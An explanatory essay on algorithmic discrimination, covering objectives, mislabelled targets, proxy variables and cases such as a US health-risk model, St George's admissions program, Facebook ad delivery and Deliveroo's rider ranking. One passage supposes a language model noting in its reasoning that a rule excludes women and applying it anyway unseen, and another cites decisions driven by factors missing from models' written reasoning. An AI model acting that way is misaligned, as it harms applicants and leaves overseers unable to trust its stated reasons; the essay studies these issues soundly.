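# Why an AI system can make an efficient decision that discriminates without being aware of it

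## What efficient, discriminatory and unaware mean for an automated decision

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Such a system can do its task very well and still leave people worse off because of their race, sex, age or disability, even though nobody instructed it to. Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers study this problem, often called algorithmic discrimination, but they use its main terms differently.

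Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website for a loan of 5,000 euros and is refused within seconds. The bank's system has put her chance of default at 12 per cent, and the bank lends only to people below 10 per cent. Her postcode raised the figure because past borrowers from her district often failed to repay. She belongs to an ethnic minority, as do most people in the district, but the bank holds no data on ethnicity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses a similar example. The bank will probably say that the refusal was efficient, the woman that it discriminated against her, and somebody else that the system was unaware of what it was doing, and all three claims may be true.

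### How a system learns to decide

In older systems, experts wrote the rules by hand. Most current scoring systems come from machine learning, in which a developer, the organisation that builds the system, supplies past cases and a program finds patterns in them. For a bank, each case is an old loan with features, such as the borrower's income, debts and postcode, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. In a simple version, the program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, predicts the outcome of each loan, compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The result is a model, a formula that turns a new applicant's features into an estimate. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen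 Borgesius, 2022) gives the example that a person with characteristics E, F, G and H has a 5 per cent chance of not paying back a loan.

A feature can be useful in this procedure without causing the outcome, as long as it reliably correlates with it. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance to people whose house number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that such addresses presumably correlated with accidents in the companies' records.

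To turn the estimate, or score, into a decision, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to decide about people) must choose a cut-off. If *p* is the chance of default, *g* is what the bank earns on a loan that the borrower repays, and *l* is what it loses on a default, then lending pays on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If *g* is 400 euros and *l* is 3,600, the cut-off is 400/4,000, or 10 per cent. For the woman at 12 per cent, the bank's expected gain of 352 euros is less than its expected loss of 432, so it refuses the loan.

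A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes decisions differently. Its developer trains it on a large body of text to predict the next word, then trains it further to give answers that people prefer. The deployer gives it an application and a written instruction, and the model answers yes or no, sometimes with reasons. In the experiments of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model plays a loan officer who approves or rejects applications, or a screening agent who decides whom to interview. Nobody has to fit such a model to past loans, so there may be no single label or visible cut-off to inspect.

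### Efficient at what

An objective is the quantity that developers build a system to maximize or minimize. The bank's objective is its expected profit from lending. A decision is efficient if it scores as well on the stated objective as the available data and budget allow.

Efficiency here describes the lender's rule more than its decision about any one person. Of a hundred applicants to whom an accurate model assigns a 12 per cent risk of default, about 88 would have repaid, and the woman may well be one of them. A loan officer who spent an afternoon on her bank statements might find that out. If such reviews cost more than they save, refusing her without one is still the efficient choice. A decision can also be efficient for an objective that nobody should have chosen.

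*Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes an employer that gives job applicants a "suitability score" from a model trained on earlier successful applications. Applicants score higher for slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. Those who score well go on to get good reviews and quick promotion, so the predictions are accurate, and the employer never examines why these traits go with success. But managers write the reviews, and if they favour men, the model accurately predicts unequal outcomes. We therefore can't infer that a system treats groups alike because it does well on its objective, or that it predicts badly because its results differ between groups.

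### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The main EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though not all of them in every area of life. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) pairs direct discrimination with the American term disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination with disparate impact.

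Only direct discrimination depends on the reason for the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* illustrates this with an employer who dismisses everyone under five feet ten. The rule refers only to height, and the employer gives no thought to anyone's sex, yet more women than men lose their jobs because women are shorter on average. Establishing direct sex discrimination would require examining how the employer arrived at a dismissal and finding that a representation of the person as a woman played a part. Indirect discrimination can be established without examining that reasoning, by counting how many women and men fall below the limit and asking whether the job really requires the height.

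A reason is different from an intention. A manager with an unconscious bias may mark a woman down because she is a woman while sincerely meaning to be fair, and that is direct discrimination without intent. Another manager may want to be rid of women and pick the height rule for that purpose, which makes the discrimination indirect and deliberate. (In EU law neither form requires intent, as *It's complicated* (2025) notes for the direct one.)

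In the loan example, the postcode corresponds to the height rule. If neither the bank's staff nor its system used the woman's ethnicity as a ground, she can only claim indirect discrimination, and whether her claim succeeds depends on facts about all the bank's applicants that are not in her file. Some philosophers would not call even a proven case of this kind discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eidelson uses the word only for treatment that depends on somebody's mental representation of the trait, and sees the law on indirect discrimination as a useful tool against inequality. The encyclopedia itself defines discrimination generically as disadvantage because of a trait, which covers both direct and indirect forms and leaves open whether either is wrong.

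### Four meanings of "aware"

"Unaware" is the least clear of the three terms because people use it to mean at least four different things.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The system receives the protected characteristic as data | The list of features, or the text of the application |
| Encoding | The numbers inside the model carry the characteristic although nobody supplied it | Measurements inside the model |
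| Recognition | The system identifies that its decision disadvantages a group and treats that as a reason for or against it | Its outputs, and how they change under test |
| Human knowledge | The people in charge know of the disadvantage | Documents, audits, interviews |

In computer science, "unaware" usually refers to inputs. "Fairness through unawareness" is the practice of leaving sensitive attributes out of the data, and a system without them is called blind. Both *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judge the practice generally insufficient, because a name or a place of residence can stand in for the missing attribute. A system can also receive a sensitive attribute without using it, as when a credit model has a column for age but gives it a weight of zero. And a system can use such an attribute heavily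 without recognizing the effect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that in the 1980s an employee of a British medical school wrote an admissions program that gave negative weights to women and to non-white applicants, in order to reproduce the choices of earlier human selectors. The program only added up numbers and had no means of registering that the sums put anyone at a disadvantage.

A neural network turns an image or a text into successive layers of numbers, and it encodes a trait, such as a patient's race, if the trait can be predicted from those numbers better than by chance. To test for this, researchers can freeze the network and train a small second model to guess the trait from the numbers alone. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports this test on networks trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. The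 layer just before the diagnosis carried significant information about age, race and sex. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience guessed the same traits from 480 chest X-rays, and the model's internal features held more demographic information than the radiologists could extract. A hospital could use such a model for years without anyone suspecting that it encodes these traits.

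A model may carry the information without using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) treats use as a separate question that researchers do not yet know how to settle. For the same reason, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate legal tests for "proxy capacity" and "proxy use".

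*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's internal representation of competence influences its decisions. The study, which covered three small open language models, averaged a model's internal numbers over sentences in which users present themselves as experts, then subtracted the average for self-described novices to get an internal direction for competence. Pushing a model along that direction changed its hiring answers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, approved 49.6 per cent of candidates without intervention, 74.6 per cent when pushed towards expertise and 24.8 per cent when pushed away from it. In a separate question-answering task, changing only the gender, race or income that a user mentioned also moved the model along this direction, often with little change in how complex its answers were. The evidence is strongest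 for income, whose effect also appears in the answers. It is weaker for gender and race, and the paper's note on the averaged results reports no significant differences.

A factor can influence a decision without the system recognising the disadvantage it causes. An ordinary scoring model cannot recognise a disadvantage in this sense, because it outputs only a number and nothing in its formula represents harm to a group. Language models can write about discrimination at length, so whether they recognise a disadvantage has to be tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models résumés with identical work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns and other cues. In a separate check, four of the models named the intended group for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 per cent of the time, but for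 White versions they mostly answered that they could not tell. In the main task, all five gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by about 1 to 3 per cent, partly because of gender-coded adjectives and phrases in the résumés. Each request showed only one version of a candidate, so the gap was not visible in anything a model read. These figures cannot show whether a model recognised the disadvantage. When a model doesn't mention a factor, that is also hard to interpret, since *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports decisions that shift with factors missing from the models' written reasoning.

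A system might also recognise a disadvantage that its owners know nothing about. A language model could write in its reasoning that a rule against career breaks will exclude more women, and apply the rule anyway, without anyone at the company reading that reasoning. Probably more often, neither the system nor its owners have noticed the disadvantage. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that demands a deposit of 1,000 euros from people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987, because 5 per cent of such customers left unpaid debts. Everyone else in the neighbourhood pays 100 euros. The company does not know that 90 per cent of the first group have dark skin. A company that did know could choose the same criteria on purpose and give its system no data on skin colour. Customers can seldom tell whether the company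 knew. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an applicant whom a bank turns down online sees neither the reason nor how often the bank turns down others.

None of the four meanings depends on whether machines are conscious. Someone who is certain that computers have no experiences could still check each one by examining files, measurements, outputs and people. Many philosophers also count the results of implicit bias in people as direct discrimination, even though the bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, works below the level of what a person experiences. A harder question is whether an encoded characteristic is the kind of representation that makes a decision direct discrimination, because the philosophical accounts were written about beings with minds.

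### The order of an investigation

Someone explaining the refused loan would start with the objective and the label, because they determine what the refusal was efficient at. They would then check which features carry information about ethnicity, and whether the model gains from those features for that reason. If a language model took part in the decision, they would test whether it recognises what drives its answers. Next, they would measure the gap between groups and search for a less discriminatory alternative, a rule that serves the bank about as well with a smaller gap. A disadvantage is much harder to justify if the bank could have avoided it at little cost. These facts help in judging whether the disparity is wrong, and then who is morally responsible for it and who is legally liable, who may be different people.

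## Checking what the system was told to optimise

A bank can usually find out which features raised a refused applicant's estimated risk. It may have more trouble explaining why its system estimates that particular risk rather than another, because a developer made that choice long before the application, often by using whatever outcome the old records contained. Anyone investigating the refusal has to reconstruct that choice first.

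### What counts in training

To fit the bank's model, a program needs a measure of how wrong a rule is. Take *n* old loans. Loan *i* has features *xᵢ* and a label *yᵢ*. Training looks for the rule *f* with the smallest average error:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ is the penalty for one wrong prediction, and Σ adds up the penalties over all the loans. Rules are compared only on this total, and a lower total is better. The formula has no term for harm to an ethnic minority, so even severe harm of that kind has a weight of zero.

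Suppose rule A and rule B each misjudge 80 of 1,000 past borrowers. Rule A's mistakes fall evenly across the city, while 60 of rule B's mistakes are refusals of minority borrowers who in fact repaid. Both rules have an average error of 8 per cent, so training does not favour either, and the bank may end up with either one depending on the arbitrary weights the program started from. Training would select rule B if it misjudged 79 borrowers instead of 80.

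A conscientious loan manager who learns that applicants' religion improves the predictions can accept the statistics and still refuse to use religion, because she thinks it is the wrong kind of reason for turning somebody down. Moral reasoning includes asking which reasons may count at all, and can reject a reason even if it improves predictions. By contrast, training gives a feature weight only because it lowers the error. That error is averaged across borrowers, so a corrected mistake about one cancels out a new mistake about another, regardless of any complaint the second borrower might have.

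This is a contrast between two procedures, and many loan managers fall short of the better one. Language models may not fit the contrast as neatly because they learn from text full of moral argument, so investigators have to test them separately.

### Putting a price on the gap

Developers can write a moral concern into the objective. Instead of maximising usefulness *U* alone, they maximise

*U* − λ*D*

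where *D* is the gap between groups and λ (lambda) is the amount of usefulness they will give up to shrink the gap by one unit. Say that one lending rule earns the bank 100,000 euros and leaves a gap of 12 percentage points in approvals, and that a more even rule earns 97,000 euros with a gap of 4 points. The even rule saves 8 points for 3,000 euros, so it wins once λ exceeds 375 euros a point. With λ at zero the bank is back at its original objective. The data can tell the bank what the 8 points cost, but they contain no information on whether that is a price worth paying.

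People also have to choose *D*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses three versions: the difference in approval rates, the difference in approval rates among those who truly belong in the positive class, and the difference in accuracy. These can disagree widely. In Adult, a well-known income dataset, 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women earn more than 50,000 dollars. A model that predicted every income correctly would have a gap of 20 points on the first version and no gap on the other two. Penalising the first gap would therefore push a flawless model into making mistakes. A developer may have good reasons for doing so, but those reasons will not come from the dataset.

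A penalty is still weaker than the loan manager's refusal, because at any finite λ enough extra profit will outweigh the gap. A fixed limit on *D* comes closer to a refusal, though somebody has to set the limit. In both cases, it is the developers who are concerned about the gap. Their changes give the formula different weights but don't make it any better able to recognise a disadvantage.

Many objectives don't include *D*, and some are poor descriptions of what their owners want. The cases below come from different decades and kinds of system. They are best read as history, because the owners have since changed or dropped several of the systems.

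### A stand-in for the real goal

American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used model had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims and medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

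The model did not receive race as an input. Its stated goal was to predict health needs, but it was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had almost the same spending. At the median score, Black patients averaged 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. An auditor who checked the predictions only against spending would have found very little wrong. The researchers also checked them against the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

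Spending understated how ill Black patients were, because they generated on average 1,801 dollars less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Their data do not show how much each contributes. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

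Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They excluded race and varied only the label each model was trained to predict. The table shows the results for the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
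| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the one trained on cost captures the most cost, and the one trained on chronic conditions captures the most illness. Each is efficient at something, and a hospital could defend any of them as a guide to who will benefit. Yet the choice of model can nearly double the share of Black patients among those selected.

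An investigator can expose this fault by checking whether the label means the same thing in every group. To do this, they take people from different groups who received equal scores and compare them on a second outcome that is closer to the real goal. Ordinary checks tend to miss the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

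The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. When the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

Regulation took until May 2024, when the US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule extending the ban on discrimination in health programmes to tools that support decisions about patient care. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, presents the rule as a response to the kind of problem that the spending label caused, and notes that the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. The 2026 essay still cites the rule as part of the federal code, at 45 C.F.R. § 92.210,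 but this doesn't show how actively the department enforces it.

### Copying past decisions

Sometimes the label is itself a human judgement. The admissions program at St George's, a medical school in London, marked down women and non-white applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, recounts how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing candidates for interview. The school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. Dr Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form did not mention race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth.

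The program succeeded at its objective. The editorial stresses that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. But because it was consistent, it applied the panel's prejudices to every applicant.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) how he discovered the bias. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same candidate as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Low scores led to an interview, so the school would have interviewed the candidate as a white man and rejected the same candidate as a non-white woman. Evans had raised the problem internally in 1984, but his manager had told him to keep it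 confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong.

Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote this more than thirty years later, but an official inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's regulator in this field, supports the core of his account. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. According to the editorial, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, and the school offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

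St George's program was discriminatory, but comparing the school with its neighbours would have suggested otherwise. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The editorial described the comparison as worrying because of what it suggested about the other schools, which presumably made the same kinds of choices but had no program that anyone could inspect.

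Checking a system of this kind means finding out who made the decisions it learned from and whether the deployer would defend those decisions today. A high rate of agreement with past decisions is not reassuring, because a system that faithfully copied a biased panel would also have one. Collier's test of changing only the characteristic worked because the program took sex and race as inputs. It would have detected nothing in a system that was not given sex or race but had learned the same preferences through other features.

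Ceccon and colleagues have measured how much damage such labels do when training aims only at accuracy. In seven datasets, they changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training, much as a biased panel would record good candidates as bad ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. On the Adult data, a simple model trained on correct labels identified a smaller share of high earners among women than among men, by 8 percentage points. Changing a fifth of the women's positive labels raised the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them raised it to 55. Removing four-fifths of the women from the training data instead left the gap at 9 points, and it reached 21 only when all of them were removed.

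Collecting more records on a neglected group may therefore help little if biased people wrote the labels. The size of the effect varies, however. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, even changing every positive label made no statistically significant difference. The researchers attribute this variation largely to how well the other features reveal a person's group.

### The cheapest audience

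A sound goal and accurate data can still produce a disparity if one group costs more to serve. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The website ran a plain advertisement, "Information about STEM careers", on Facebook in 191 countries and instructed the platform to show it to men and women over 18. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million. Among people aged 35 to 44, it was shown 45 per cent more often to men.

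The researchers checked three likely explanations for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167 per cent against 0.131 per cent), which counts against the idea that the platform had learned that women ignore such advertisements. Women also do not use Facebook less than men, according to the company's figures and industry surveys. Local attitudes did not appear to explain the gap either. World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality did not predict where it would be larger, although these figures were missing for many countries.

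The remaining explanation was price. When somebody opens a page, the platform holds an auction among advertisers, based on their bids and how likely the person is to click. The careers website offered at most 20 cents a click in most countries, the same for everyone. If shops bid 25 cents for young women and 15 cents for young men, the website's 20 cents wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, and the website gets its clicks at the lowest available cost. Facebook's bidding advice to advertisers showed that women were on average the more expensive audience, especially in the age groups with the largest gaps. One possible reason, based on data from an online retailer, is that women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy something.

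This explanation is an inference, since Facebook did not disclose rival bids or how it used them to decide each auction. The website paid practically the same for women's clicks as for men's, 12.087 cents against 12.086, but this does not rule out the explanation. Those averages cover only the auctions the website won, and its single maximum bid meant that it lost the more expensive ones. The researchers also ran a similar campaign on three other platforms, and men saw the advertisement more often on all of them.

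The economist Gary Becker argued that competition should limit discrimination, because an employer without prejudice can cheaply hire the people whom others reject. This result challenges his argument because the group that misses out costs more to reach, so saving money makes the disparity worse. Tucker told Scientific American that the same would apply to advertisements for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

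Reading the code would probably not have alerted anyone to the problem. Lambrecht and Tucker think an inspector would have found an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down, which looks harmless unless you know what other advertisers are paying. An investigator should ask which people are cheapest to reach under the stated objective, and look for a group that responds at least as well as others but receives less.

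The obvious remedy for the website was to run separate campaigns for men and women and bid more for women, but the platform rejected this because US law does not allow an employer to aim a job advertisement at one sex. The researchers suggest that platforms give advertisers the option of distributing a campaign equally across groups, which amounts to adding a *D* to the objective. Their test was run before the end of 2017, and Facebook's owner, Meta, has since faced legal challenges over how it delivers job advertisements.

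### Reasons with no place in the data

Until November 2020 the food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy by two statistics, reliability and participation. Reliability fell whenever a rider did not log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked work session. Participation rose when a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 pm, Friday to Sunday. Each Monday the top 15 per cent of riders could book sessions for the following week from 11:00, the next 25 per cent from 15:00, and everyone else from 17:00, when most of the work had gone. One rider testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, between 13 and 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

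Three trade unions sued, arguing that the ranking punished strikes, and the Tribunale di Bologna decided the case on 31 December 2020. A rider on strike misses a booked session, which lowers their reliability, and may lower their participation too if the strike is on a weekend evening. Deliveroo answered that a striking rider could log in and then refuse every order. But the app accepted a log-in only from inside the booked delivery zone, so a striking rider would still have had to report for work to avoid the penalty. So would a rider who was ill or at home with a sick child.

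The objective was dependable cover at mealtimes, and for that purpose a worker who went on strike, fell ill or overslept was simply absent. All three had the same entry in the data, and better statistics could not have separated them because the system had no field for the reason. Most people would think the reason matters a great deal to whether a worker deserves to lose next week's shifts. It also matters in Italian law, because the courts count union activity among the "personal beliefs" that discrimination law protects.

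The court found indirect discrimination and, according to Gabriele Fava, ordered Deliveroo to pay damages to the unions. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) calls the decision the first Italian ruling on algorithmic discrimination and probably the first in Europe, and examines whether the discrimination was really indirect. Many commentators call the ranking "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that this was the name of a separate algorithm for assigning orders.

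In a passage of the judgment that a union official quoted to VareseNews (2021), the court observed that "when it wants, the platform can take off its blindfold". It attributed the ranking's failure to make distinctions to a "conscious choice" by the company to favour availability. The company had therefore decided what the system could detect, even though the system itself recognised nothing.

To find a fault like this, one can list the facts that would change a fair-minded person's view of a case and check whether the system can receive them. The fault shows up when two people with very different reasons get the same treatment, and one invented pair is enough to demonstrate it. In the Deliveroo case, the unions did not have to identify any rider who had lost work. Documents can also reveal much about a system whose formula is secret. Deliveroo never explained to the court exactly how it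 calculated the statistics, and the judge worked out how the system operated from the standard contract, the company's web pages and witnesses from both sides.

Deliveroo asked the court to close the case, saying that riders' statistics had no effect on booking after 2 November 2020. The judge went ahead because the unions also wanted a finding that Deliveroo had discriminated in the past, and compensation for it.

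### Whether the target alone is to blame

One could object that the fault here lay in the target someone chose, not in the optimisation, and that a better target would have solved the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues lean this way, writing that "label biases are fixable" and that developers need to change only the labels they feed in, not their procedures for fitting models.

Their experiment is strong evidence for this, because changing only the label, while keeping the same patients, features and training method, changed who would get help. It also fits the view, which Swisher shares, that defining the target is a normative decision even when it looks technical. At St George's, the harm came from the decision, made before any code was written, to treat the panel's gradings as correct.

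The careers advertisement fits the objection less well. It was reasonable for a small website to want cheap clicks, and the gap came from the bids of companies selling other products. The website had no more accurate label to switch to. It or the platform could only have added a second goal, about who sees the advertisement, and accepted a higher cost.

Better labels can also be hard to get. The number of chronic conditions in a medical record includes only those that somebody has diagnosed, and Ceccon and colleagues list underdiagnosis among the common sources of label bias. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the improved label still understates their needs, though by less than cost does.

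Optimisation also preserves mistakes in the target. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". More data and better training would have made the model predict spending more accurately and left sick Black patients no better off. A person with the same instructions might notice a patient who plainly needs help but has a low score, and make an exception. Training makes no exceptions for reasons the objective leaves out. The objection is therefore right about where to make the repair, but it understates why the repair is necessary.

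Human exceptions may do little to correct a score. Doctors at the hospital had the final say on most enrolments and could use information from patients' medical records to depart from the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the difference is well within chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

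## Finding data that stand in for a protected characteristic

A bank accused of ethnic discrimination may answer that it holds no data on ethnicity. Even if this is true, it may do little to settle the complaint, because other columns in the bank's files may contain much of the same information. An investigator needs to find out which columns do, and whether they are useful to the system because they indicate ethnicity.

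### Why deleting the column fails

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 each from two ethnic groups, A and B. The north of the city is home to 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, and everyone else lives in the south. In both areas, 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B would repay a loan. A repaid loan earns the bank 15 euros and a default costs it 85, so lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 85 per cent.

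The bank deletes the column for ethnic group and trains its model on postcode alone.

| District | Group A | Group B | Repayment rate | Profit from lending to everyone there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 88% | 1,500 euros |
| South | 100 | 400 | 82% | −1,500 euros |

When the bank can see only postcodes, it earns the most by lending in the north and refusing applicants in the south. It then approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, and earns 1,500 euros. Lending to everyone would earn it nothing. If it could see ethnic group, it would lend only to group A and earn 2,500 euros. Deleting the ethnic group column therefore costs the bank 1,000 euros and narrows the gap in approvals only from 100 percentage points to 60.

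The reason lies in how a blind prediction is put together. Let *r*(*x*, *g*) be the share of people in group *g* with features *x* who repay, and let *P*(*g* | *x*) be the chance that someone with features *x* belongs to group *g*. The best prediction that ignores the group is then

*r*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *g*)

where Σ adds up over the groups. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, obtain this identity from the law of total expectation, a basic rule of probability. In words, a blind prediction is the average of each group's outcome rate, weighted by the chance of belonging to each group. In the north that is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80, or 88 per cent. In the south it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80, or 82 per cent. The two sums contain the same repayment rates and differ only in the weights, which are the ethnic make-up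 of each district.

Within each group, postcode doesn't help predict who will repay, so it is useful to the bank only as an indicator of ethnic group. Because it is an imperfect substitute, the bank refuses 100 members of A in the south who are as reliable as those it accepts in the north, and it lends at an average loss to 100 members of B in the north. These 200 decisions account for the missing 1,000 euros.

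The identity also shows that deletion would work if every district had the same ethnic mix, because the weights would then be equal everywhere, or if the groups repaid at the same rate within each district. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an insurance example of the second case, in which the permitted features depend on the protected characteristic, yet including that characteristic in the calculation doesn't change the price.

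A second bank operates in a city where the same two groups live in the same places. Both groups repay at a rate of 88 per cent in the north and 82 per cent in the south, perhaps because a large employer in the south is cutting jobs. This bank also lends only in the north, with the same profit and the same approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent for the two groups. But knowing an applicant's ethnicity would not improve its predictions. People refused by the two banks would see no difference between them, and many of the tests described below would not distinguish them either.

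### Useful because it tracks a group

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by two conditions. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the company at least partly because it does so. Both banks meet the first condition, but only the first bank meets the second.

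Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the definition with a life insurer whose model charges members of a particular Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because many members presumably joined after cancer in the family. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to its model, membership would probably no longer help predict claims. So membership is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer added applicants' race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. Black applicants would still pay more, but Prince and Schwarcz would not count that as proxy discrimination by race.

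The main claim of "Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data" is that machine learning makes unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law withholds a directly predictive trait, meaning one that carries information about the outcome that no permitted data capture more directly. According to the paper, a training program looks for any pattern that reduces its error, without a theory of which patterns make sense. Once the trait is withheld, every feature that correlates with it becomes useful for prediction. If the company also removes the obvious substitutes, the program will use less obvious ones, such as television habits or location data. Adding more data makes more substitutes available.

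Whether a program needs substitutes for a protected trait depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Sometimes the trait causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease practically guarantees the illness, so an insurer's program that cannot use the genetic test would predict the illness better with data on who visits the website of a Huntington's support group. In other cases, the trait stands in for something that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little data on how carefully each person drives. Devices that record sudden braking now supply some, and a program that has these data may no longer need substitutes for sex.

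In other cases the trait matters only because the company left out something it could have measured. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job that requires height. A hiring program without data on height might use sex to estimate it, and one that also lacked data on sex might use applicants' Netflix viewing to estimate sex. If the company recorded height, the program would need neither substitute. Prince and Schwarcz accept that this kind of proxy discrimination is avoidable and may decline as companies collect better data. An investigator looking at the first bank would therefore want to know why group B repays less often. If the reason is lower or less stable income, measuring income directly could make the postcode redundant.

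The prediction of inevitability also assumes that the remaining data are rich enough to reveal the trait. Some fields have much richer data than others.

### How much the other data reveal

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made this problem well known among lawyers with *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They use the computer scientists' term "redundant encodings" for cases in which other data happen to encode membership of a protected class. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes this passage, and one of the examples he gives is a 2009 study of Facebook. It found that the share of a man's friends who identified as gay men strongly correlated with his own sexual orientation, so his friends could reveal his orientation even if he left it off his profile.

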